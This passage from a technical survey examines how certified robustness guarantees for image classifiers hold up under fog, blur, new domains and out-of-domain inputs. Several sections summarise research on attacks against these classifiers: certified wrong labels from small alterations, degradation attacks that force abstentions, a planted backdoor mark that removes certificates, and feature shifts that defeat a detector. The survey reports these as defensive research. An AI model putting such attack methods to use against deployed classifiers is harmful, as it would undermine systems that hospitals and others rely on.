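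On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter model classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. That is only half a point more than the 40.7% BRONet certified in 2025 with 86 million parameters and extra generated images. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for a radius of 1.0, which certified 22.4% but classified only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. Extending the guarantee to a radius seven times as large therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points.

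These models still use a piecewise-linear activation function, despite the 2023 advice, although one later step computes a Euclidean length, which isn't piecewise linear. They contain no attention layers, which transformers such as current language models depend on. An attention layer multiplies parts of its input by other parts, so its slope can grow without limit as the input grows, and it has no global Lipschitz constant. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

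### Correctness at a new input

Like any certificate, a Lipschitz bound guarantees a stable prediction, not a correct one. A network that gives every input the same scores has a K of zero, yet it would be wrong 90% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

For a new photograph, the margin bound is usually too weak to help. Suppose a network with an L of 1 has a margin of 0.6 on a CIFAR-10 image, just enough for a certificate at 108/255, and light fog brightens every value in the image by 0.1. The foggy image is about 5.54 away from the original in the ℓ2 norm, so the margin could fall by up to 7.8, which puts the lower bound at about −7.2. This bound is still valid, but it allows a wrong class to outscore the correct one by twelve times the original margin. The network may well classify the foggy image correctly, but only a test on similar images can show whether it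 does.

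## How do certified models behave under natural distribution shift?

Even a mild change can move a photograph outside a certified ℓ2 ball. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each value by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the image by √150,528/255, or about 1.52. That is three times a radius of 0.5, at which Cohen and colleagues could certify 49% of ImageNet test images in 2019. In the ℓ∞ norm, the same brightening is a change of only 1/255, well within a bound of 8/255. But fog that brightens every value by 0.1, or about 25/255, far exceeds that bound.

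Distance from the original image doesn't by itself determine how well a certified model classifies an input outside its verified region. With noise at σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy of a 224 × 224 image lies about 97 from the original, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5. The image gets a certificate of that size only if the base network classifies most such copies correctly. A network can therefore handle noise far outside its verified region and still misclassify an image with light fog. Researchers have tested certified models on shifted images, and their results seem to conflict.

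### Certified radii in noise, blur and fog

In a 2021 preprint, *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images under 15 simulated corruptions, each at five levels of severity. They trained the classifiers in three ways, all with σ = 0.25: on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues had done; with SmoothAdv, which also uses adversarial images; and with MACER, which rewards large certified radii.

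Each corrupted image got its own new certificate, so the results show how much certified robustness a developer would get from the same model in worse conditions. They don't show that any certificate for a clean image failed. Robustness was measured by the average certified radius, which can fall because the model makes more errors, because the radii are smaller, or both.

The table gives some of the results, averaged over the five severities.

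| Images | Noise training | SmoothAdv | MACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.483 | 0.509 |
| JPEG compression | 0.440 | 0.483 | 0.503 |
| Motion blur | 0.338 | 0.423 | 0.422 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.477 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.361 | 0.381 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.137 | 0.175 | 0.185 |

Sun, Mehra and colleagues sorted the corruptions by spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. Noise has a high frequency because it changes from pixel to pixel, and fog has a low one because it varies over broad areas. For the noise-trained classifier, the average radius fell by 6% on the high-frequency group, 23% on the middle group (mostly blurs) and 35% on the low-frequency group. The losses were larger at the highest severity, where the paper's text reports a drop of up to 54% on low-frequency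 corruptions and a figure caption gives 56% for the middle and low groups together.

Frequency explains only part of the variation in the table. Within the low-frequency group, the noise-trained classifier's average radius fell by only 5% under brightness changes, but by 59% under fog and 70% under reduced contrast. Without fog and reduced contrast, the group's loss would have been about 15%, less than the loss under the blurs.

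Some of the certified radius lost under fog and reduced contrast may reflect the images rather than a weakness of the model. Both corruptions pull pixel values closer together. Moving every value halfway towards the same grey halves the distance between any two images, so even a classifier that stayed perfectly accurate would have about half as much room before it met an image of another class.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute the fall in certified radius to the models, noting that the best adversarially trained and augmented networks kept a high accuracy on the same corruptions at every severity. But this compares the accuracy of one set of networks with the certified radius of another. They didn't report the plain accuracy of the smoothed classifiers, which may have fallen much less than the radius.

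This objection matters less on ImageNet, where the losses were severe. With σ = 0.5, the noise-trained classifier had an average radius of 0.600 on unaltered images and 0.256 on corrupted ones, a fall of 57%. On foggy images the average was 0.013. Since no radius is negative, at most 2.6% of those images can have been correctly classified with a certified radius of 0.5 or more. Gaussian noise cut the average radius by 43%, although high-frequency noise of this kind did little harm on CIFAR-10.

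### Changing one frequency at a time

A second experiment avoids the problem with contrast by adding a pattern of fixed size to each image. Sun, Mehra and colleagues used wave patterns, each with a single spatial frequency and direction. They scaled every pattern to an ℓ2 norm of 4, treated the colour channels separately, and randomly added or subtracted the pattern. They certified 200 altered CIFAR-10 images for each pattern.

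All these patterns move an image equally far, well beyond any radius that smoothing can certify at σ = 0.25. With all three training methods, the average certified radius stayed high for fine patterns but was below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies. So even at the same distance outside the original verified region, whether a model's certified radii stay high depends on the pattern.

The noise used in training is a plausible cause. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, while natural photographs are strong at low frequencies and very weak at high ones, so the noise mainly obscures fine detail. Training on noisy images therefore encourages a network to ignore fine detail, but exposes it to little change in the broad pattern of light and dark.

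*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) mentions a similar weakness in adversarially trained ImageNet networks, which lost robustness to low-frequency corruptions such as reduced contrast. These networks were trained on attacked images, so the weakness isn't unique to smoothing.

### What FourierMix repairs

Sun, Mehra and colleagues designed FourierMix, a training method that exposes the network to changes at all frequencies. It uses a Fourier transform to split a training image into waves of different frequencies, multiplies the strength of each wave by a random factor, and randomly shifts its peaks. It then reassembles the image, blends it with a rotated or otherwise distorted copy, averages three such blends, and mixes in some of the original. Because the random factors multiply the existing strengths, low frequencies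 change by about the same proportion as high ones.

The method also adds a penalty to the training loss when the network gives different predictions for different versions of the same image. The next table separates the effects of the two ingredients on CIFAR-10-C. All four networks were also trained on Gaussian noise.

| Training | Unaltered | Mean of 15 corruptions | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
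| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.235 | 0.185 |
| FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.220 | 0.160 |
| FourierMix and a two-level penalty | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.275 | 0.220 |

The full method raised the mean radius on corrupted images by 27%. A consistency penalty without FourierMix achieved most of that gain, raising the mean from 0.363 to 0.439. FourierMix contributed more in fog and low contrast, its intended cases, but the best network still lost about half its mean radius in fog. On ImageNet, the best mean radius was 0.041 in fog, compared with 0.751 on unaltered images.

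Adapting the noise-trained network to each corruption did not help either. Sun, Mehra and colleagues tried this with 500 unlabelled images, and the mean radius fell from 0.363 to 0.356 or 0.357, depending on the method. They suggest that 500 images were too few.

The noise-trained classifier averaged 0.314 on ten other corruptions of CIFAR-10, ahead of AutoAugment, an older way of varying training images, at 0.304. On the original 15 corruptions, AutoAugment was ahead, with 0.372 against 0.363. A developer who tests a certified model on one set of corruptions can't assume that its ranking will hold on another.

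### Certified training on corrupted digits

Smoothing and certified training may respond differently to corruption, because certified training uses worst-case bounds instead of random noise. In a 2025 benchmark, Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks from six certified training methods on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the handwritten digits. Each network was trained at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1 or 0.3, without the corruptions. For comparison, they also tested networks from ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training. They measured accuracy on corrupted digits divided by accuracy on unaltered ones.

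Certified training often did better than ordinary training by this measure, sometimes by a lot. It did especially well on "canny edges", which replaces a digit with its outline, and beat adversarial training there, but adversarial training did better on "stripe". The clear failure was brightness, where both certified and adversarial training did worse than ordinary training.

Mao and colleagues first call brightness the only exception, but then write that certified training either greatly improves or significantly worsens results, depending on the corruption. The second description is safer to rely on. They found that failures usually occurred on corruptions where adversarial training didn't help either, and suggest that robustness to these corruptions conflicts with adversarial robustness.

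The thresholds that Madry and colleagues found in their adversarially trained MNIST network suggest how such a conflict could arise for brightness. Brightening the whole background could push it past the thresholds all at once. Mao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and certified networks may work differently.

Models with higher certified accuracy didn't reliably do better on corrupted digits. The bound used in training made little difference for most corruptions, so training at 0.3 instead of 0.1 did not generally make models more tolerant. Mao and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10-C that are consistent with these findings.

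### New drawing styles and a new hospital

The corruptions discussed so far alter existing test images. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) used images from different sources in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. Their main dataset for certification was PACS, which shows the same object classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained smoothed classifiers on some of these domains and certified them on one left out of training.

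The average certified radius of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell by only about 6% in the unseen domain. A larger transformer network had a higher average radius there than ResNet-50. Alhamoud and colleagues also certified robustness to changes such as rotation and translation, by smoothing over randomly transformed copies instead of noisy ones. They found that much of this robustness also carried over to the unseen domain.

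The 6% figure probably makes the models look better than they were. Alhamoud and colleagues describe their measure as the average radius of correctly classified images. If they left misclassified images out instead of counting them as zero, a drop in accuracy wouldn't lower the average. For networks trained with noise, accuracy on noisy images at a noise level of 0.25 fell from 91.4% in the training domains to 75.1% in the unseen one.

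They then tested whether certified robustness carried over better to domains that looked more like the training data. They measured similarity with the FID, which compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two image sets. The FID predicted the results poorly. Photographs were the domain least similar to the other three, with an FID of 34.3, yet they had the best results. For translation, the average certified radius was 0.1 higher on photographs than on the training domains.

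Pretraining may explain this. The researchers say their adversarially trained networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs. If the smoothed networks did too, photographs were absent only from the last stage of their training. The FID between the PACS domains would not reflect that pretraining.

Alhamoud and colleagues also used Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours. They trained on images from four hospitals and tested on the fifth. For changes to pixel values, certified accuracy fell four times as much as on PACS, even though all the Camelyon17 images came from the same kind of examination.

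Robustness can also fall much faster than ordinary accuracy. One adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 95.3% in the four training hospitals to 91.4% in the new one, while its accuracy under attack at 2/255 fell from 83.3% to 61.0%. A hospital that checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed most of the change. The robustness figures were measured with attacks and are not certified.

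On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras in different places, robustness almost disappeared at a new location. The same kind of training gave 52.9% accuracy under attack at the familiar locations and 4.0% at the new one. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images there from 44.1% to 27.5%. Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains, but this case is a large exception, and they certified no models on this dataset.

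### Smoothed models on natural photographs

In 2020, Taori and colleagues ran the broadest test of robust image classifiers on natural shifts, evaluating 204 ImageNet models, including smoothed ones, under 213 conditions. Some conditions used simulated corruptions and attacks, while others used only unmodified images, such as video frames or ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

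Models that are more accurate on the standard test set are usually more accurate on new photographs too, whether or not they were trained for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from standard accuracy. They defined effective robustness as a model's actual accuracy on the shifted set minus this prediction. If ordinary models with 70% standard accuracy typically reach 58% on the shifted set, a robust model with the same standard accuracy that reaches 61% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

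On ImageNetV2, smoothed models had effective robustness close to zero, such as −0.31 and 0.23 points, meaning they did about as well as ordinary models with the same accuracy on the original ImageNet test set. Across all the models with some form of robustness training, resistance to attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.05).

Results were more positive on YTBB-Robust, a dataset of frames from online videos, where a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images and smoothed with σ = 0.25 had an effective robustness of 5.0 points. But networks trained on greyscale or JPEG-compressed images gained as much or more, so the gain may not come from certification. The curve also fitted this dataset less well than the others, partly because its categories don't match ImageNet's.

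Taori and colleagues also ran a test closer to what a certificate promises. They took groups of neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to a person, and counted a model as correct only if it classified every frame in the group correctly. Models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. Yet the robust ResNet-50s were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these groups than an ordinary ResNet-50. Robust training had made their predictions steadier, but had reduced their accuracy by more than the added steadiness could make up.

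For new photographs, the only approach Taori and colleagues found that helped on several datasets was training on much larger and more varied data, and the gains were small and inconsistent. Some adversarially trained models did well on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One was 22.7 points above the curve and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) gives similar evidence on corruptions, though it used no certificates. It measured how consistently 13 models kept their predictions when clean images were perturbed, a property closely related to the vote in smoothing. Ordinary accuracy ranked the models on unseen corruptions almost perfectly (correlation 0.99). Once the analysis controlled for accuracy, consistency added nothing useful (0.08). Consistency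 did correlate with effective robustness (0.79), but accuracy left little variation among these models to explain.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different measures. Suppose fog lowers an ordinary network's accuracy from 90% to 63% and a certified network's from 50% to 45%. The certified network keeps 90% of its accuracy and the ordinary one 70%, so the ratio that Mao and colleagues used favours certification. If ordinary networks with 50% accuracy typically fall to 30% in fog, the certified network's 45% also gives it an effective robustness of 15 points. But the ordinary network is still the better choice for foggy conditions, because its accuracy there is 18 points higher.

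On MNIST this hardly matters, because all the networks classified over 98% of unaltered digits correctly. It matters a great deal on CIFAR-10, where certified networks trained at 8/255 in the same benchmark had accuracies of 48% to 54% on unaltered images, against 91.3% for ordinary training. Even if such a network lost no accuracy under corruption, an ordinary one could lose over 35 points and still be more accurate.

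The studies also used different baselines, so their findings can both hold for the same model. Sun, Mehra and colleagues mainly compared each smoothed classifier with itself on clean images. That comparison can show that fog removes most of a classifier's certified robustness, but not that smoothing makes a network worse in fog than ordinary training does. Mao and colleagues compared certified networks with ordinary ones and found that whether the certified networks did worse depended on the corruption.

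The type of shift also matters. The radius of a smoothing certificate depends on the size of the predicted class's majority, so a shift that lowers the network's confidence will shrink the radius even if the prediction stays correct. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared the loss of confidence in ordinary networks under image corruptions and under subtype shift, where the inputs are new varieties of a familiar class, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. At the same loss of accuracy, corruptions lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average and subtype shift by 9.9.

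If smoothed networks behave similarly, corruption would reduce certified radii more than new subtypes would, even when both cause the same number of errors. That would help explain why the radius fell so much in fog and so little on PACS. It would also mean a network could make many mistakes on new subtypes while its certificates stay large, which is the more dangerous case.

How well statistical guarantees hold also depends on the kind of shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied classifiers that may decline to answer, with a guarantee on the precision of the answers they do give. In one test on user requests, precision fell to 75.3% when the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%. Correcting for the exact new mix brought precision back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the right answers changed while the requests stayed the same, no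 such correction was possible without new labels.

### Certifying the shift itself

Since a ball of pixel changes rarely contains a natural shift, some researchers certify against the shift directly. *GSmooth* (2022) takes the vote over randomly transformed copies of an image, such as copies with different amounts of zoom blur, and certifies a range of transformations. It tested only the types of CIFAR-10-C corruption that have no random element, and the method improved accuracy in most cases.

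Another approach uses a generative network instead of a formula to describe the shift. Researchers train the network to produce shifted versions of an image, with a few numbers controlling the output, and join it to the classifier. A verifier then checks every image the generator can produce within a range of those numbers. The 2024 verification contest included such a benchmark for MNIST digits under shear, which slants an image sideways. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes these shifts as important in practice but less studied than norm-bounded perturbations.

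These certificates also cover only a limited range of variation, and the number of certified images can drop steeply as that range grows. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applied the method to ordinarily trained classifiers, using 100 correctly classified images for each shift. For shear, the verifier certified 76 images when the control numbers could vary by 0.1, but only 4 when they could vary by 0.2. Some of the other 96 may have been robust but could not be proved so within the limit of 20 minutes per image.

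## Does a certificate reveal that an input is out of domain?

A hospital that uses a classifier has no labels for the images that arrive each day, so it can't measure accuracy on them directly, but it can compute a certificate for each one. If certificates usually failed on inputs from outside the declared domain, the hospital could treat a failure as a warning and send the image to a doctor.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) formally define such a run-time check in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. The system returns its prediction only if it can certify the input at a declared bound ε, and otherwise abstains. They consider most verifiers too slow for this and recommend Lipschitz bounds.

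Suppose an attacker has altered an image by at most ε. If the altered image passes the check, the original lies inside the altered image's certified ball and gets the same prediction, so the attack has failed. The theorem guarantees nothing about inputs that don't pass, and it doesn't address whether an input belongs to the domain.

### Mistakes on traffic signs

In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024), Franco, Lorenz and colleagues measured how often correct and incorrect predictions can be certified. They trained four small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs and ran a bound-propagation verifier on the test images. The verifier had no access to the labels, so it could certify that a prediction, right or wrong, would not change under small ℓ∞ perturbations.

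Requiring a certificate at a small bound removed about 75% of the misclassified images but only about 11% of the correctly classified ones. In the paper's matching round-number example, the requirement reduced correct answers from about 90 to 80 per 100 images and wrong answers from about 8 to 2. The error rate among answered images therefore fell from about 8% to 2.4%. But the network had correctly classified 10 of the 16 images that the check removed, so a failed certificate made a mistake much more likely, though still less likely than a correct answer.

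The bounds are tiny. With an ordinarily trained convolutional network and an ε of about 0.003, less than one brightness level, around 75% of all images were correct and certified, and 1% were wrong and certified. Two networks without convolutional layers did worse, with only about 50% of all images correct and certified when 2% were wrong and certified.

Franco and colleagues compared networks across all bounds using the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct prediction keeps its certificate up to a larger ε than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Perfect separation gives 100, and random guessing gives 50. The table shows the AUC and accuracy of the two convolutional networks on unaltered and altered signs.

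| Test images | Adversarial training: AUC | Accuracy | Ordinary training: AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.7 | 90.8% | 85.7 | 92.7% |
| Blurred | 82.4 | 85.7% | 79.7 | 91.7% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 77.2 | 71.9% | 69.0 | 63.8% |
| Shrunk to as little as a tenth | 54.4 | 38.6% | 50.9 | 38.6% |

Both networks made the most mistakes on the shrunken signs, where they were wrong more than 60% of the time. Their certificates were also worst at separating right answers from wrong ones there, doing barely better than chance.

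The AUC does not fall strictly in proportion to accuracy, although Franco and colleagues conclude that it does. Blurring lowered the ordinary convolutional network's accuracy by 1 point and its AUC by 6 points. The smallest network had a higher AUC on rotated signs (70.4) than on blurred ones (66.9), even though its accuracy was 19 points lower on the rotated signs.

These figures compare right and wrong answers within one set of images. They don't show whether altered signs lose their certificates more often than unaltered ones, as they would have to for a missing certificate to warn that an input is out of domain.

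### Certificates far from the data

For some inputs far from the training data, theory predicts high confidence instead of a warning. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that if you scale almost any input far enough from the origin, a ReLU network will assign one class a confidence close to 100%. Confidence here means the softmax probability computed from the class scores.

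A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor β moves it outward along a straight ray. The ray can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so it must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the gap between any two class scores changes at a constant rate as β grows. Unless two classes are exactly tied for the fastest growth, one class's score exceeds all the others by a margin that grows without limit, and the network's confidence in that class approaches 100%.

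Franco and colleagues extended this argument to certificates. In the last region, a perturbation of a given size can lower the margin by only a fixed amount, while the margin keeps growing with β, so eventually no perturbation of that size can change the prediction. Their theorem assumes that the whole ball around the input fits inside the region. This eventually holds for almost every direction, because the region's boundaries also get farther from the ray.

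For example, suppose class A scores 3x₁ + x₂ and class B scores x₁ + 2x₂ + 5. At the input (β, β), A scores 4β and B scores 3β + 5, so A's margin is β − 5. Changing each input value by at most ε changes the margin by at most 3ε, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is (β − 5)/3. This radius is 5 at (20, 20) and 65 at (200, 200), even if no training example had a value above 10. Franco and colleagues scaled one input by factors of up to 10,000, and the largest ε they could certify grew in proportion.

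Both papers point out that images are bounded. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an image whose brightest value is 0.8 can be scaled by at most 1.25. The theorem therefore matters more for inputs with no natural limit, such as raw sensor readings, and doesn't determine how a traffic-sign network responds to a photograph of a cat.

The high confidence comes from the ReLU network's piecewise-linear form, and other classifiers can avoid it. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, give every class almost equal confidence far from the data. They also trained ReLU networks to have low confidence on images of random noise and on the alterations of that noise that an attack found raised confidence most. This training also lowered confidence on unrelated images, but it does not guarantee low confidence on a new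 one.

### Photographs in place of traffic signs

Franco and colleagues also tested certificates on foreign images, meaning images from outside the declared domain. They trained a larger network on all 43 classes of traffic sign, then gave it CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers. In the next table, the AUC is the chance that a random traffic sign keeps its certificate up to a larger ε than a random foreign image. For comparison, the table shows how well the network's softmax confidence separated the two kinds of image.

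| Training | CIFAR-10: certificate | CIFAR-10: confidence | House numbers: certificate | House numbers: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 57.9 | 61.4 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 55.4 | 58.1 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| With random noise | 60.4 | 61.6 | 72.0 | 83.5 |
| With foreign images | 18.9 | 97.9 | 34.2 | 97.7 |

Certificates were worse than confidence at identifying out-of-domain inputs in every row. For the PGD-trained network, using a bound small enough to certify 95% of the traffic signs also meant certifying 95.5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so a check at that bound would have given no useful warning.

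The last row shows a network that was also trained to give low confidence to foreign images, a method called outlier exposure. Its confidence separated signs from photographs almost perfectly, but its certificates usually held up to a larger ε on the photographs than on the signs. Reversing the rule, so that a certificate that holds up to a larger ε counts as evidence of a foreign image, would give an AUC of 81.1 on this network but do worse than chance on the other three.

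A likely reason is that even a small margin gives a large certified radius if it can only fall slowly. A traffic sign might have a margin of 10 that can fall by 1,000 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, for a radius of 0.01. If training has made the scores nearly flat around foreign images, a photograph might have a margin of only 0.1 that can fall by 1 per unit, for a radius of 0.1. The network would then have low confidence in its answer but a large certified radius. Franco and colleagues similarly suggest that outlier exposure makes the network's gradients more stable on foreign images, but they didn't test this. They also treat the result as confirmation of their theorem, which seems too strong, because the theorem is about inputs scaled without limit and these were ordinary photographs with bounded pixel values.

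On handwritten digits, certificates were more informative. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network, they separated MNIST digits from letters with an AUC of 81.9, from Japanese characters with 87.1 and from pictures of clothing with 78.3. Softmax confidence scored 79.3, 85.5 and 85.7 on the same comparisons. But a standard detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data scored above 91 on all three. Certificates were also slow to compute, taking about 20 minutes per 1,000 images for each value of ε on the largest network.

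Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tested a related signal without certificates. They made many noisy copies of each image and measured how much a detector's score varied between them, expecting more variation for foreign images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against six foreign datasets, this instability had an average AUC of 70.5, while the median of the same noisy scores reached 83.7. Instability did better only on the house-number dataset. They note that very foreign images can have low but highly stable scores, so their final detector rewards stability only when the median score already suggests a familiar image.

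### Adversarial examples with certificates

An altered image can also have a valid certificate for the wrong class. Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the classifier predicts A below 0 and B above it. An attacker moves an input from −0.3, where A is correct, to 0.5. The classifier now predicts B with a certified radius of 0.5, and the certificate is valid because every point within that radius is classified as B. The original input is 0.8 away, outside the radius. This doesn't contradict the 2023 theorem, which covers only alterations of up to 0.5 when ε = 0.5.

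Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that real image classifiers can give an altered image a wrong label with a large certified radius. Their alterations were large in norm but hard for a person to notice. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues reported that much smaller alterations can have the same effect on smoothed ImageNet classifiers. The certified radius around the wrong label was often at least as large as the original image's. They stress that these certificates remained valid, and warn against treating a large radius as evidence of a correct label. Cullen and colleagues likewise conclude that certificates can't distinguish clean inputs from tampered ones.

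A run-time check does give some protection close to a verified region, though. Suppose an original input has certified radius R, and an altered version gets a different prediction but passes a check at radius ε. Certified balls with different predictions can't overlap, so the two inputs must be at least R + ε apart. So at distances between R and R + ε from the original, the system either gives the original's prediction or abstains.

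With R and ε both equal to 0.5, this rules out changed answers up to a distance of 1.0, twice the certified radius. Attacks have found many errors in that zone, and the check would reject all of them. The guarantee applies to natural changes as well as deliberate ones, but fog or a new camera usually moves an image much farther than 1.0. The check will also reject some inputs that the network classifies correctly.

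### Harmless inputs that fail

*Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that run-time robustness checks are inherently over-cautious, even with a complete verifier. On the same line, where the prediction changes at 0, an input at 1.5 passes a check at ε = 1 because the nearest change of prediction is 1.5 away. If a perturbation of size 1 moves the input to 0.5, the prediction is still correct, and no perturbation of that size to the original input could have made it wrong. But the ball of radius 1 around 0.5 extends to −0.5, where the prediction is different, so the check fails and the system abstains.

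The original would have to be more than 2 from the boundary to pass the check after any move of up to 1. More generally, even if no move of up to ε can cause a wrong answer, such a move can still force an abstention unless the input is robust out to 2ε.

The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt network certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 68.6% at twice that radius. With a run-time check at 36/255, an attacker limited to changes of that size couldn't cause a wrong answer on any of the 81.7%, but might be able to make the system abstain on the 13.1% that had a certificate only at the smaller radius. Sensor noise or a slight change in exposure could also make it abstain, so an input near a decision boundary can fail the check even when it is well inside the declared domain.

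Attackers can also cause abstentions by tampering with training. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) tested MNIST digit classifiers with a planted backdoor, which is triggered by a particular mark on the image. Adding the mark lowered the share of images with certificates by up to 85 percentage points, while the classifiers appeared normal on unmarked images. Such attacks matter because a system that abstains has to use a fallback, such as a human reviewer, which generally costs more or is less accurate.

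### Detectors with guarantees on foreign inputs

Another approach is to prove guarantees about the detector that flags out-of-domain inputs. Franco and colleagues describe three early versions. Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combined a classifier with a statistical model of where the training data lie. The combination guarantees that confidence falls as an input moves away from the data, which an ordinary ReLU network can't guarantee.

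In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) used interval bound propagation to prove an upper limit on a network's confidence throughout an ℓ∞ ball around an out-of-domain image. Suppose a network has two classes, and throughout the ball one score stays between 0.1 and 0.3 and the other between 0 and 0.2. The scores differ by at most 0.3, so the softmax confidence is at most about 57%. A detector that flags everything below 60% would flag every image in the ball. However, training with such loose bounds made the networks less accurate at their main task.

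*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) avoided most of that loss by adding a separate network that distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Franco and colleagues (2024) still considered the results too weak for practical use, because most results across several detection measures and test sets were below 50%.

Like other certificates, the guarantees from interval propagation cover only balls around particular images. A proof that confidence stays low around one photograph of a cat doesn't rule out high confidence on another.

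Work from 2026 has improved detectors' resistance to attack, though not always with proofs. Stoica and colleagues tested their detector against attacks that make out-of-domain images look in-domain, and the reverse. They report that its AUC under attack is up to 40 points higher than that of earlier methods, but describe this resistance as empirical.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a detector with a certified limit on false alarms (familiar inputs wrongly flagged as foreign). In a stress test, an attacker moved the internal features of each foreign input partway towards those of the nearest familiar example. The table gives the average results.

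| Share of the distance moved | Familiar inputs flagged | Foreign inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The certificates held at every attack strength, while detection almost disappeared. The detector already missed nearly four in five out-of-domain inputs when an attacker had moved them a quarter of the way to a familiar example. Misses are more understandable after a move of three-quarters. A certified limit on false alarms doesn't prevent this, because a detector that never flagged anything would also satisfy the limit.

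## Can a guarantee weaken gradually instead of stopping?

A guarantee can weaken gradually if it states how much performance may drop at each distance. The margin and vote floors described earlier do this for single inputs, but they limit only the score. Researchers have also proved bounds on average accuracy over whole populations of inputs. If the inputs in use differ from the test inputs by a stated amount, accuracy falls by at most a stated number of points.

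### Accuracy under a measured shift

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, proved such a bound for a variant of randomized smoothing. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn the original distribution into the shifted one. If a tenth of the photographs move by 1 unit and the rest stay put, this distance is at most 0.1. The bound assumes that the labels stay the same.

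The model makes one randomly altered copy of each input and returns the network's classification of that copy. It therefore needs only one pass through the network, unlike the smoothed classifiers of 2019, which take a vote over many altered copies. However, it may give different classifications if it is run on the same image twice.

To prove the bound, pair an original input with its shifted partner. The random copies of the two inputs come from two overlapping distributions, and the chance of a correct answer can differ between the partners by at most the share of probability that does not overlap. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and partners a distance d apart, that share is

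ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1.

The curve of ψ rises fastest at zero and then flattens. Spreading the movement unevenly over the inputs therefore can't do more damage than moving them all by the average distance. With σ = 1, moving every input by 1 can cost up to 38 points of accuracy, while moving half of them by 2 can cost up to 34. So for a shift with Wasserstein distance ε,

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − ψ(ε).

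Kumar and colleagues plot this bound for colour shifts of CIFAR-10 photographs, using σ = 10. A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by powers of 2, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The three exponents describe the shift, so doubling the red and halving the green is (1, −1, 0), which has length 1.41. The bounds in the table are calculated from the formula, assuming an accuracy of 87% before the shift.

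| Average colour shift ε | Largest possible loss (points) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 87.0% |
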